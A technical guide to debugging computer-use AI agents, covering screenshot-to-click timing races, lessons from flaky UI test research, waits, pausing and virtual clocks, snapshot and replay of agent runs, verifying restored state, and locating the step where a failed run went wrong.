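| 0 ms | The harness takes a screenshot. The button is 400 pixels from the top. |
| 150 ms | The harness sends the screenshot to the model. |
| 2,000 ms | A notice loads above the button and pushes it down by 80 pixels. |
| 6,400 ms | The model replies with a click at the button's old position. |
| 6,500 ms | The click lands on the notice. |

The timings are realistic. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds (range 3.18 to 13.23) between screenshot and click for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. Chen and Wang built a test task with this kind of notice, which appeared after two seconds. Clicks aimed at the button's original position missed in all 100 trials. If the notice had taken longer to load than the model took to answer, the same clicks would have hit the button.

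The opposite mistake is to take the screenshot too early. Suppose the agent clicks "Save" at 0 ms, the harness takes the next screenshot at 500 ms, and the dialog closes at 1,200 ms. The screenshot still shows the dialog, so the model treats the first click as failed and clicks "Save" again. The second click arrives at about 7,000 ms and lands on whatever was behind the dialog.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao et al., 2026) measured both problems on 100 OSWorld tasks. With the standard harness and one of the two models tested, the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle after an action, and 15.8 seconds at the 99th percentile. In 9.6% of steps, the agent relied on a screenshot taken while the screen was still changing. In 17.4% of steps, the screen changed between the screenshot and the action.

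Most of those changes were probably harmless because they happened away from the action's target. The area around the target changed in only 1.2% of clicks and other targeted actions. But if these changes are independent, about 30% of runs with 30 targeted actions would contain at least one.

Chen and Wang distinguish four ways in which timing can make an agent fail:

- Missed: the relevant information disappeared before the harness captured it.
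- Stale: newer information was available, but the agent decided from an older screenshot.
- Invalidated: the action was right when the agent committed to it, but the screen changed before it arrived.
- Late: the action arrived after the opportunity had passed.

The total delay does not show which of these happened. In two of their runs, an agent clicked on a notification 400 ms after its last screenshot, but the notification had already disappeared. In one run, it disappeared after the agent had committed to the click, so delivering the click faster might have helped. In the other, it disappeared before that, so the agent needed a more recent screenshot. To distinguish these cases, the harness has to record the screen while the model is generating its response. Su and colleagues captured ten frames per second, which is enough to time a change to within about 100 ms.

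### Causes of flaky interface tests

Developers of websites and phone apps have dealt with similar races for years, because automated tests also click on screens that are still changing. Romano, Song and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests*, examined 235 flaky interface tests from 62 web and Android projects and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Tests | Main subtypes |
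|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous waiting | 106 (45%) | Rendering (61), animation (26), network loading (19) |
| Logic of the test script | 45 (19%) | Loading things in the wrong order (22), dependence on other tests (12) |
| Environment | 44 (19%) | Platform faults (34), layout differences (10) |
| Interaction with the testing tool | 40 (17%) | Incorrect interaction (24), selecting page elements (16) |

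Asynchronous waiting means the test moves on before something it started has finished. In a network-loading case, a test created a label and then asked the server for all labels before the server had stored the new one. In a rendering case, a test waited until a button was visible, but a fading overlay still covered it and could block the click. In an animation case, a chart's axes and bars moved separately, and the test sometimes checked their positions between the two movements.

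Romano and colleagues found the tests by searching code changes and closed bug reports for words such as "flaky", so their percentages describe only flakiness that developers noticed and dealt with. In 73 cases, developers removed or disabled the test. Poor waiting is also common outside user interfaces. *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (Schroeder, Phan and Chen, 2025) attributes 18 of 53 flaky tests to it, and four of those 18 fixes only made the failure less likely.

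In *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing*, Pei, Sohn and colleagues (2023) reproduced 49 flaky tests from 26 projects. In 34, the unreliable step waited for a page element, and in 15 it waited for a set time. Developers repaired 31 of the 49 by adding or lengthening a timed wait, including 16 that had been waiting for an element. Pei and colleagues suspect that developers often can't tell which element to wait for. In the tests that already used a timed wait, the average wait rose from 466 ms to 1,282 ms.

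These findings also apply to agents, with one difference. A test script issues its next command within milliseconds, so it tends to act before the page is ready. An agent's model usually takes several seconds to respond, and most pages have loaded by then. But the harness, like a script, takes its screenshot within milliseconds of an action, so a missing wait probably does the most harm just before the screenshot. Waits also matter when the model requests several actions in one reply, because the harness may execute the second before the first has taken effect.

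### Waiting long enough

The simplest remedy is a fixed sleep after every action. The official agent scripts for OSWorld use sleeps of 0 to 10 seconds. A short sleep produces premature screenshots, while a long one wastes time and may cause the agent to miss a message that appears briefly.

A harness can instead wait for a condition, such as the appearance of a search result. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *WEFix*, compared the two approaches on 122 flaky web tests:

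| Wait after each command | Tests fixed | Average extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 89 | 133% |
| 0.5 seconds | 106 | 242% |
| 1 second | 118 | 422% |
| 2 seconds | 122 | 784% |
| Until a condition holds | 120 | 16% |

The tool records how the page changes after each command, picks the three properties that changed last, and makes the test wait until all three have their final values. It failed on two tests because the relevant change happened inside a third-party tool and never appeared in the page's elements.

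The comparison is biased toward waits of any kind, because Liu and colleagues made the tests flaky by deleting waits that developers had added. They also judged flakiness from ten reruns, which are too few to catch tests that still fail occasionally. The difference in speed is too large for these two problems to explain.

This method requires knowing in advance what the finished page looks like. The author of a test script knows that, but an agent chooses its own route, so its harness needs a more general condition.

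A harness can wait until the screen stops changing before it takes the next screenshot. But a video or a blinking cursor may never stop, and a page may pause halfway through loading. Su and colleagues handle the first problem by ignoring very small changes and the desktop clock. For the second, they trained a small model to predict whether a still screen has finished changing. Their harness waits for 0.3 seconds of stillness, runs this model, and takes the next screenshot if the model's confidence is at least 99%. If its confidence never reaches that threshold, other rules limit the wait to ten seconds.

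On OSWorld, their full system, which can also cancel outdated actions, reduced the share of steps with a premature screenshot from 9.6% to 2.6%. In a separate single run, it spent 113 seconds per task outside the agent's model calls, compared with 180 for a rule based on stillness alone. The success rate hardly changed, at 68.0% compared with 66.3% for the standard harness. On 49 web tasks where the page changes by itself, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. But the standard two-second pause scored 33.3% when they reimplemented it in their own harness, so a gap of a few points may be chance. A learned judge can also add variation between runs, so the harness should log each of its decisions.

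Some harnesses leave part of the waiting to the model. A prompt reproduced in *Lost in Recovery* (2026) includes a warning that applications may take time to start, and a suggestion to wait and take another screenshot if a window doesn't open. Each extra wait requires another model call, and the approach works only if the model detects that the screen is still loading.

Developers can also disable animations, as one project in Romano and colleagues' collection did by setting the length of every animation and transition to zero. This is easy and worth doing on a test machine, but it doesn't help with slow servers. It can also break a page that enables a button only when a transition ends, because browsers send no end event for a transition of zero length.

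None of these waits helps if the screen changes while the model is generating its response. The harness can compare the screen with the original screenshot just before clicking and query the model again if they differ, but the second call also takes time. Chen and Wang tried this on a balloon moving at two pixels per second. The original click hit the balloon in all 100 trials, but querying again failed in every trial because the balloon kept moving during the second call. Querying again worked in 99 of 100 trials when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still. When debugging, it is better to log the difference and let the original click go ahead, so the failure isn't hidden.

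### Stopping the clock while the model thinks

A more thorough remedy is to pause the environment during each model call:

1. The harness executes the action and lets the virtual machine run for a fixed time, say two seconds.
2. It takes the screenshot and immediately pauses the machine.
3. It sends the screenshot to the model and waits as long as necessary.
4. It resumes the machine and delivers the next action at once.

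With pausing, the notice in the first example could still appear before the screenshot or after the click, but the model's response time, including delays from a busy model server, would no longer affect which happens.

Pausing the machine can cause other problems. Servers outside it keep running, so connections may time out and login sessions may expire. If the machine's clock jumps forward when it resumes, several timers may go off together. Xu argues that freezing the whole operating system would break dynamic applications and spoil the experience for users. That is a good objection to pausing a computer someone is using, but it matters much less on a test machine if the harness also pauses the local websites. Even then, two runs may differ slightly, because the processor can schedule programs differently during the two seconds the machine runs.

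For a single web page, a virtual clock is a lighter alternative. The harness replaces the functions that the page's scripts use to read the time and set timers, then moves the time forward itself. A notice that should appear after 2,000 ms appears when the harness has advanced the clock by 2,000 ms, however long the model takes. Playwright, a widely used browser-automation tool, can install such a clock. The clock affects only the page's scripts, so videos, the site's server and other programs on the desktop continue in real time. The server may also reject requests if the page's clock differs too much from its own.

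### Replaying the order of events

During replay, a recorder can return a saved model response in milliseconds, so a click that originally came 6.5 seconds after the screenshot may arrive before the notice has loaded. Restoring the original delay helps only if the page loads at the same speed as before.

It is more reliable to reproduce the order of events than their times. Dong, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Concurrency-related Flaky Test Detection in Android Apps*, describe a tool that does this, called FlakeScanner. One of their examples is a test that opens a screen, clicks a button and checks that the app has found the phone's location. A background thread fetches the location, and the test fails if that thread is too slow. To make the location arrive just before the click, FlakeScanner would:

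1. suspend the background thread
2. let the test run until it is about to click, then suspend the test
3. release the background thread and wait until it delivers the location
4. release the test.

Keeping the background thread suspended until after the check would produce the failure instead. Neither procedure depends on how fast the phone is.

An agent's log might record that a price update arrived after the harness took screenshot 12 but before it delivered click 12. During replay, a proxy between the browser and the server can hold the price update until the harness has taken the screenshot. The proxy then releases the update, and the harness clicks once the new price is on the page. With a desktop application, the harness can trigger a notification at the right point, but controlling the application's own background work requires access to its threads.

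This reproduces the order of only the events that the recorder logged, so other events can still happen in a different order. When exact timing matters, as with an on-screen balloon that moves continuously or a login session that expires after a set period, replay must control the clock as well as the event order.

### Provoking a suspected race

If a developer suspects a race but rarely sees it, deliberately delaying one event may make it happen every time. *Reproducing Timing-Dependent GUI Flaky Tests in Android Apps* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a technique that uses a single such delay. According to the program of ISSTA (2024), where they presented it, the technique reproduced 73 of 80 flaky tests in an average of 1.71 runs, and the failures then recurred consistently over 20 runs. This is much more targeted than slowing down the whole machine or using rr's chaos mode, but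 the developer or the tool has to find the right event to delay.

Deliberate delays can also expose unnoticed races. *Flaky Test Detection in Android via Event Order Exploration* (Dong, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021) reports that FlakeScanner found 45 of 52 known flaky tests and 245 unknown ones among 1,444 tests by trying different event orders.

A developer can replay an agent's saved model outputs and change only the delay. Suppose the original click came 6.5 seconds after the screenshot and the suspected cause is a price update. The developer could make the update arrive 2, 4, 6, 7 and 10 seconds after the screenshot, with ten runs at each setting. If every run fails when the update comes before the click and none fail when it comes after, the order almost certainly matters. Chen and Wang included a similar control in their notice task, where the notice appeared after either 2 seconds or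 14 seconds, by which time the agent would normally have clicked.

Sometimes it is easier to reproduce a timing failure by changing a threshold than by changing a delay. On a slow Android device, a testing tool's click can last so long that the device treats it as a long press, which may open a "Remove" menu instead of a page. Romano and colleagues note that developers can reproduce this failure by shortening the time a press must last to count as a long press.

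A forced failure shows that the race can cause the problem, but not that it caused the original failure. For that, the original log should show the same order of events. Delays should stay within a plausible range, since holding a response for a minute may just trigger a timeout that no user would see.

### The objection to pausing

Pausing the environment can hide failures that users will meet, because their computers don't pause. One of Chen and Wang's agents took 5.3 seconds to click on a notification that disappeared after four. It succeeded in every trial when the environment paused and in none when it didn't.

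The effect is probably much smaller in ordinary office work. In Su and colleagues' OSWorld runs, better timing changed the success rate by less than two points with one model and slightly more with the other, and neither change was clearly beyond chance. But OSWorld is poorly suited to detecting timing failures, because most of its screens change little by themselves. Chen and Wang also list nine live benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena, that keep running while the agent thinks. Only one of these can penalize an agent for acting late, through an optional time limit.

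The objection is right about evaluation, because a developer who wants to know how well an agent will serve users should test it live, at the speed users will get. It is much weaker against pausing during debugging, where the difference between paused and live runs is useful evidence. If a task fails in 30% of live runs but passes 20 paused runs in a row, timing is almost certainly involved. If it fails just as often when paused, the developer can stop looking for a race with the model's response, though the harness may still be taking screenshots too early.

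A developer can narrow the cause further with Chen and Wang's other condition, in which the screens keep changing but the chance to respond doesn't expire. An agent that fails under this condition has trouble with the changing screens themselves. On the moving balloon and notification tasks, their baseline agent passed every trial under this condition and failed every live trial. It had understood the screen correctly, and its clicks failed only because they arrived after the task had changed.

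## Returning to an earlier step and checking that the state is the same

Suppose an agent fills in an expense claim over 40 steps and picks the wrong cost center at step 14. To test whether a different prompt would change that choice, a developer needs the computer as it was just before step 14. Running the first 13 steps again with a live model is an unreliable way to restore that state, because the agent may take another route and never reach the same form.

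The harness can return to an earlier step by repeating the recorded actions from a clean start or by restoring a snapshot it saved during the run. Either way, the restored state can look right and still differ from the original, so the developer also has to check that they match.

### Re-executing the recorded actions

Re-execution needs only the clean starting snapshot and the action log. The harness resets the machine, carries out actions 1 to 13 without calling the model, and stops. This method works for any step, including one that nobody thought important during the run.

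Replay takes longer as the number of steps grows. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 14.2 seconds to return to an earlier step this way on coding tasks. Repeating the agent's commands took about half of that time, and restarting its program and reloading its data took most of the rest. Replay is slower on a desktop because the screen has to settle after each click. At two seconds per action, returning to step 150 takes five minutes.

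Long re-executions are also fragile. If each action has a 99% chance of having the same effect as in the original run, a sequence of 150 actions will match the original throughout only 22% of the time. At 99.9% per action, it will match 86% of the time.

The harness can catch many of these errors by checking the screen before it acts. When *PreAct* reruns a stored program, it checks that the element specified for each step, such as the button for creating a contact, is on the screen, and stops if it is missing. For debugging, the harness can compare each screen with the recorded screenshot, ignoring the clock, and stop at the first difference.

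Re-execution has one large advantage over a snapshot, which is that the programs repeat the same operations and so normally end up with the same hidden state, including things nobody would have thought to save. But the state still needs checking. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an earlier study that rebuilt AppWorld states at 590 points by re-executing recorded code. It checked a hash of the code, which shows that the same code ran, but nobody measured whether the resulting states matched.

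### What a snapshot contains

People use "snapshot" for a saved copy of anything from a conversation to a whole computer. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 agent systems that can return to an earlier point and grouped them by whether they restore the agent's own records, its working files, or the machine. The table below also includes process snapshots and desktop containers.

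| What the snapshot covers | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's messages, task progress and pending steps | LangGraph, CrewAI | Files and running programs |
| Files in a project folder | Hermes, Cline | Running programs, installed software and files elsewhere |
| Running programs and their memory | CRIU | The contents of files on disk |
| A desktop in a container, with its files and programs | TClone | Connections to outside servers |
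| A virtual machine's disk and memory | E2B | Everything outside the machine |

Snapshots in LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, are little help with a desktop. If an agent at step 40 restores its snapshot from step 14, the conversation returns to step 14 but the screen still shows step 40.

File snapshots can omit some files and intermediate versions. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves a project's files just before changing them. By default it skips files larger than 10 MB, and it saves each folder at most once per conversation turn. If the agent edits a spreadsheet three times in one turn, the developer can return to the version before the first edit but not to the versions after the first and second edits.

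The harness has to restore files and running programs together. If LibreOffice has a spreadsheet open when the harness puts an older version of the file on the disk, the window still shows the newer figures, and if the agent clicks "Save", LibreOffice may write them over the restored file. If the harness restores only the program, the program's memory refers to files that have since changed. The conversation also has to be restored to the same step. Cline, a coding assistant, lets users restore the files, the conversation or both, and restoring just one creates a combination that never existed in the original run.

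A graphical desktop has still more state. *TClone* (Huang, Asch et al., 2026) lists items including browser tabs, cookies, windows, the clipboard, terminal sessions and local services. Some of this may sit outside the container that the harness saves. If the applications run in a container but draw their windows through the host's display software, the host keeps the clipboard and window state. After a restore, an application's record of what is on the screen may then differ from the host's. TClone avoids this by running the display software inside the container too. A snapshot of the whole virtual machine also avoids it.

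### How long snapshots take

Dong, Du and colleagues built DeltaBox, a system for saving and restoring an agent's files and processes. Using the same recorded coding runs, they compared it with other methods, including E2B and CubeSandbox, which run agents in small virtual machines, and CRIU, a standard Linux tool for saving running programs.

| Method | Average time to save | Average time to return |
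|---|---|---|
| Re-executing recorded commands | 0.31 s, once per run | 14.2 s |
| CRIU with copies of the files | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox is fast because little changes from one step to the next. In these runs, an average step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data. To save the files, DeltaBox makes the current version read-only and puts later changes in a new layer on top. To restore them, it switches back to the old set of layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the process that shares all unchanged data with the running one. If it had to discard the frozen copy, it loads the process from a saved image, which takes about 9 milliseconds.

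These times probably don't carry over to desktops. The frozen-copy method works only if the process has a single thread and no child processes, while browsers and office programs have many of both. DeltaBox also leaves out the operating system's kernel and any files outside the project folder.

TClone was built to copy live desktops. It briefly freezes the desktop, records which programs are running and how they relate to one another, and creates a second desktop that shares the first one's memory. Each desktop gets its own copy of a piece of memory only when one of them changes it. The original continues running while TClone writes the snapshot to disk. On an ordinary desktop computer, making 16 copies took about 10 seconds and used about 9 GB of memory, compared with more than 50 seconds and 14 GB for CRIU.

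Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system in *TimeTravelContainer* that needs no administrator rights or changes to the operating system. They tested it on chip-design software, which is slow to load. Copying a running session took 1.03 seconds for one design, compared with 86.5 seconds for saving the session and loading it into a new process. For a larger design, the times were 3.01 and 185.7 seconds. They did not test agents that use a graphical desktop.

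Both sets of figures are for copying something that is still running. A developer usually investigates hours or days later and has to load the state from disk, and neither paper reports how long that takes. One workaround is to keep paused copies from several points in a run until the run is graded, then write them to disk only if it failed. TimeTravelContainer can pause a copy so that it uses memory but no processor time.

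For debugging, the time to restore rarely matters once it is below a second. A continuation of 20 steps, with the model taking 6.5 seconds per step, lasts more than two minutes, so restoring in 2 milliseconds instead of 0.4 seconds makes little difference. The time to save matters more, because the harness has to save during every run in case it fails. At E2B's 1.07 seconds per save, saving at each of 300 steps adds more than five minutes. Each save also interrupts the machine, which can change the timing of page loads relative to clicks. A harness that already pauses the machine while the model responds can save the snapshot during that pause.

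Disk space is another constraint. If a desktop uses 4 GB of memory and 12% of it changes at each step, 300 snapshots take up nearly 150 GB even if each one stores only the changes. Saving every tenth step and re-executing the actions in between is usually enough, much as rr does when it runs a program backwards. DeltaBox has an optional mode based on the same idea. It takes no full snapshot after a command that only reads data, and repeats those commands when it restores. In one test, 77% of the snapshots followed such commands.

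### Emails, databases and logins

A snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't include the servers that the machine connects to. Wu and colleagues point out that a restore therefore combines the machine's old state with the current state of the outside world. If the agent sent an email at step 20 and the harness goes back to step 14, the email is still in the recipient's mailbox. The recipient may also have replied, and the agent could read that reply before it reaches step 20 again.

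Restoring a snapshot can also leave the agent logged out. The snapshot contains the browser's session cookie, but the website controls how long the cookie is valid. If a session lasts 30 minutes and the developer restores the snapshot the next morning, the agent's next click will lead to a login page. The run may then fail for a reason unrelated to the original failure. One-time codes and single-use approvals cause the same problem, because the server has already marked them as used.

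Open connections can't survive either. When TClone copies a desktop, it closes all connections to outside servers, because a server can't treat two desktops as the same client. Each copy has to reconnect, so a chat program may briefly show an error that was not on the original screen.

Many services guard against accidental repeats of an action, such as a payment, by asking the caller to attach a reference number to each request and ignoring a second request with the same number. This works for ordinary programs, which send the same request again after a restart. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ACRFence* that a restored agent writes its request again from scratch and may choose a new reference number, in which case the service treats it as a new request. In their test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in each of the ten trials.

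The best solution is to replace each outside service with something the harness can restore or control:

| Outside the snapshot | What can go wrong after a restore | What to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Email and chat | Later messages are already there, or the agent sends one twice | A local server that the harness restores with the desktop |
| Remote database | It contains changes from later steps | A local copy restored to the same step |
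| Login session | It has expired, or someone has used the code | A local login service with its clock set to the original time |
| Payment or booking | The agent pays or books again | A stub that returns the saved confirmation |
| Search results and live pages | The content has changed | Saved responses |

A stub is a small program that stands in for the real service. Like any replayed tool call, it should stop if the new request differs from the recorded one in an important field, such as the recipient or the amount. Zheng and colleagues propose using a language model to compare the requests, but they have not built the system. For debugging, a short written list of the fields that must match seems safer, because a model could introduce errors.

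Like archived web pages, stubs don't save changes that the agent may look for later, such as a message in the "Sent" folder, so the table suggests local servers for email and databases.

When the desktop and a local server run on separate machines, their snapshots must be from the same moment. The harness should wait until no request is in progress, pause both machines, and then save them. Otherwise the desktop may show an order that the database does not contain.

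For services with no local substitute, Dong and colleagues suggest making changes inside a database transaction that the service can cancel, holding back outgoing actions, or undoing them afterwards. Undoing is the weakest option for debugging because it often leaves traces. For example, a canceled booking usually leaves a confirmation email and an entry in the account's history.

### Checking the restored state

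The check compares the restored state with the original run, both at the restored step and for some distance after it. Continuing past that step matters because two states can look the same and behave differently. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Decide what has to match, such as the screen, the database contents or the verdict.
2. Return to step t and compare the state with the recording.
3. Run an unedited continuation, in which the harness carries out the rest of the recorded actions with nothing changed.
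4. Compare the results with the original run after each action and again at the end.
5. Repeat this for several steps in several runs.
6. Report the replay agreement rate.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such a measured rate a replay certificate and argue that a study should report one before using restored states to explain why an agent failed. None of the earlier methods they discuss reported one, although several restart agents from intermediate steps.

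The unedited continuation is also a baseline for later experiments. If the developer changes the prompt at step 14 and the agent then succeeds, the change may have helped, or the restored state may have differed from the original in a way that made the task easier. The second explanation is much less likely if the agent still fails as before when it continues without edits.

### Choosing what has to match

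The AppWorld replays by Liu and Lu are useful for making this choice. They took all 71 failed runs from 147 archived runs by an agent using a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They replayed each failure twice with the declared settings and twice with the generator resets, for a total of 284 replays, using new containers with no network access. A run counted as replayed only if both attempts matched.

The strict check required the same printed output, the same changes in 12 databases, and the same verdict and number of passed tests. The resets raised the number of matches from 42 to 68 under this check, but only from 66 to 70 when Liu and Lu ignored the printed output.

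Most of the gap came from logins. AppWorld picks each login token's expiry time at random, so one extra or missing random draw changes the text that later logins print. All 41 runs with at most one login replayed under both settings. Of the 30 runs with two or more, one replayed with the declared settings and 27 with the resets. Of the 20 runs that used several applications, none replayed with the declared settings and 18 did with the resets, but all 20 also had repeated logins, so this does not show that using several applications makes replay fail by itself.

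Resetting the generator reproduces these runs well, but Liu and Lu don't know how the original harness handled it, so this doesn't show that resetting is always the right approach. If a harness records the generator's state, there is no need to guess how to restore it.

Comparing the databases is enough to check the state if the harness will only carry out recorded actions. If a live model will continue the run, the screen or printed output has to match too, apart from a stated list of exceptions such as the clock.

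The databases should be copied before the grader runs. AppWorld's grader could redirect the benchmark's software to a different set of databases, so a copy made afterwards sometimes contained the wrong data, even though the original data was intact. If Liu and Lu had used those later copies, only 35 failures would have passed the strict check with the declared settings, and 58 with the resets.

The verdict is the weakest of these comparisons, especially for a failed run. A badly broken replay usually fails the task too, so two failing verdicts may have different causes. It helps to compare the grader's individual checks, and to test the restore method on a few successful runs, where a broken replay is more likely to change the verdict.

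*PreAct* has good examples of this, because all its stored programs come from runs that succeeded. Five of them carried out every step when replayed and still scored zero:

- A program for adding a contact filled in the form and pressed "Save", but no contact appeared.
- A program for creating a folder did not leave one in the expected place.
- A program for clearing Chrome's history left the browser in the wrong state.
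- Two spreadsheet programs produced a wrong formula and a chart with the wrong properties.

The contact program shows how this can happen even with a check at every step. According to the paper, a field problem had left the name blank. In the published version of the program, the check after typing the first name tests only whether the "Last name" field is on the screen, so it would pass even if the first name had not been entered. The final step has no check on the saved contact.

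On a set of WebArena tasks, all 48 replays of untested stored programs scored zero. Nearly all of these tasks require answering a question about a shop's data, and most of the programs read the answer from a page that had since changed.

*PreAct* resets the environment after creating a program, runs the program once, and keeps it only if it finishes and the benchmark's grader passes the result. On a set of 15 Android tasks, agents with this test solved an average of 1.2 more tasks on their second attempt at the set than on their first, while agents without it solved an average of 1.4 fewer. The test repeats every action, so it is safe only where the effects are harmless or the harness can undo them.

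### When copies agree with one another

Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that a wrong snapshot can get a perfect score if the test is to restore it several times and check that the copies behave alike. This test is tempting because it is easy to automate and needs no recording of the original run.

They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark with simulated tools that can fail at random. A fixed script, rather than a model, chose the actions. They saved snapshots in 24 different states and restored each one five times, starting every copy with the same seed as the original run. They repeated this at tool failure rates of 5% and 20%.

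| Comparison with the live run | States that differed at 5% | States that differed at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Restored snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot with the random generator's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by re-executing the recorded actions | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states at both failure rates, even where they differed from the live run.

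The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator. Suppose the live run has used 40 random numbers when the harness saves a snapshot. The live run continues with the 41st, but each restored copy starts again from the first. The copies all get the same numbers, so the same tool calls fail in every copy, but different calls fail in the live run. Unrelated random numbers would have produced differences in roughly 11 and 20 of the 24 states, and the restored copies differed from the live run about that often.

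The fixed seed had hidden the problem by making the five copies consistent with one another without making them correct. In an earlier version of the experiment without a fixed seed, the copies disagreed in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, which would have alerted anyone who checked.

Comparing hashes did not help either. A hash covers only what the snapshot contains, and the generator's position was missing from both the saved and restored snapshots, so their hashes always matched. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp deliberately changed one item that was in a snapshot, the hash revealed the change in all 45 tests.

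Liu and Lu report a similar case in the four AppWorld runs that ended with different database rows. The two replays with the declared settings had the same rows as each other but different rows from the original.

The final grade in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test never changed, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. Someone who compared only grades would have concluded that the snapshots were perfect. A model might react to an error message differently from the script, for example by trying another tool, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this.

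A useful check compares the restored snapshot with an independent source, ideally the state recorded during the live run. If that recording is incomplete, the harness can re-execute the recorded actions and compare the resulting state with the snapshot. Re-execution tends to fail when an action has a different effect than it did originally, whereas snapshot errors tend to come from missing state, so agreement between the two is fairly strong evidence that the restored state is correct.

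A restore can also do nothing. AppWorld keeps its databases open in memory, so when Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back, this had no effect and raised no error. They noticed only because they compared the contents afterwards. A simple test would also have caught this by changing a file and a database entry after saving a snapshot, restoring the snapshot, and confirming that both changes were gone.

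### Reporting the agreement rate

The agreement rate should come with the number of attempts and the comparison used. A useful report, with invented numbers, might read, "We tried to restore 30 steps from 12 runs. Two restores crashed. After continuing for ten actions without edits, 27 matched the original run's database contents, and 21 of those also matched every screenshot, ignoring the clock." The agreement rate is 90% for the database alone and 70% for the database and screenshots together. Both rates count the crashed restores in the total, because leaving them out would make the method look more reliable than it is.

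Restoring 30 different steps is much more informative than restoring one step 30 times. If the snapshot leaves something out, all 30 copies of one step may be wrong in the same way, or all may be right because the missing item does not matter at that step. Even if 24 out of 24 different steps match, the true mismatch rate could be as high as about 12%, assuming the steps were a random sample.

The restored state does not always have to match the original exactly. A developer who wants to know why the agent clicked a particular button in one run needs the same state and the same random numbers. Testing whether a new prompt lowers the failure rate requires only that the unedited agent fail about as often from the restored state as it would have from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend deciding in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then running several continuations from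 each state. The original run supplies only one continuation, so the others have to start from states rebuilt by re-execution.

Comparing failure rates between the snapshot and the rebuilt state takes many runs. Suppose the agent fails in 12 of 20 continuations from the snapshot and 10 of 20 from the rebuilt state. The observed rates, 60% and 50%, differ by 10 percentage points, but with so few runs the true difference could easily be 30 points or more. A developer who can get exact agreement with recorded actions should use that test instead, because a single mismatch then shows where to look.

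## Finding the step where the run went wrong

Restoring a run to just before step 14 helps only if the developer has a reason to suspect step 14. A failed run may have 50 or 300 steps, and trying a change at each one would take far too many continuations. The developer can usually use the recording to narrow the search to two or three steps.

### Comparing intent, action and screen

For each step, the developer lines up five items from the log: the screenshot the model received, what the model wrote about it, the action it requested, the action the harness executed, and the screenshot taken afterwards. A mismatch between two of these suggests what kind of error occurred. Suppose an agent had to file an expense under cost center 4710, and the grader rejected the result:

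| What the recording contains | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The model writes that a row says 4710, but the row says 4170 | Perception |
| The model writes that it will choose 4710, but its click is on the row below | Pointing |
| The model reads both rows correctly and chooses 4170 because an earlier claim used it | Planning |
| The model requests a click on the right row, but the harness scales the coordinates wrongly or the list moves first | Execution |
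| The saved claim has 4710 and is otherwise correct | Grading |

Grading and execution errors are the quickest to rule out, so they are worth checking first. A script can compare the requested and executed actions at every step, and flag actions that changed nothing on the screen or that the agent kept repeating. Yang and colleagues collect such facts automatically in GUI-HARVEST, their system for improving harnesses. Among other faults, they found drags with a duration of zero on 33 of 80 tasks with OpenCUA-32B, and four tasks where the harness for OpenCUA-72B had dropped the model's final signal that it was done. Either fault could easily be mistaken for a bad decision by the agent.

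The second screenshot is needed because a model may write that it has saved a file while the save dialog is still open. The model's explanation is weaker evidence than the rest of the log because the stated reason may not be what determined the action. Some providers also return only a summary of the model's reasoning. But without an explanation, the log may not show whether the model misread a row or chose the right row and clicked beside it.

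### What CUADebug found in failed runs

In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people diagnose 204 failed OSWorld runs: 144 by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30 by Qwen 3.5. They sorted the causes into five categories with 30 subtypes. The examples below come from an earlier draft of *CUADebug*.

| Category | Failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task reasoning and control | 110 (54%) | Ignoring a constraint, stopping too early |
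| Perception | 36 (18%) | Misreading text, seeing a button that isn't there |
| Grounding and interaction | 25 (12%) | Wrong coordinates, wrong type of click |
| External or system | 13 (6%) | Late response from the interface, faulty grader |
| Others | 20 (10%) | Causes outside the other four categories |

The first category is so large partly because it covers 13 of the 29 subtypes in the earlier draft, from forgotten information to badly formed commands.

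The figure for external causes looks low. It covers timing faults, crashes and grading errors, yet Dong, Ma and colleagues attributed a much larger share of OSWorld failures to grading and task faults alone in their audit. The samples differ, and some grading errors may be under "Others". But annotators may also have blamed the agent too often, because people looking for an agent's mistake in a 50-step run will usually find one, whether or not it caused the failure.

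A team should settle on its failure categories before it starts counting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro create categories as it worked through the failures in four different orders. No two of the resulting lists shared a subtype name, although some of the meanings overlapped. The only ordering that covered all 144 Claude failures ended with 40 subtypes, and the number was still rising.

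### Working backward from the symptom

The annotators confirmed the final failure and then traced it back to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake, leaving out steps that only inherited one. A developer can do the same:

1. Write down what is wrong at the end as narrowly as possible. "The chart has points but no lines" is more useful than "the chart is wrong".
2. Go back through the steps that could have affected it. At each one, check whether the agent made a new mistake or continued from an earlier one.
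3. Keep going after finding a mistake, because an earlier one may have led to it.
4. For each suspect, note the evidence and what the agent should have done instead.

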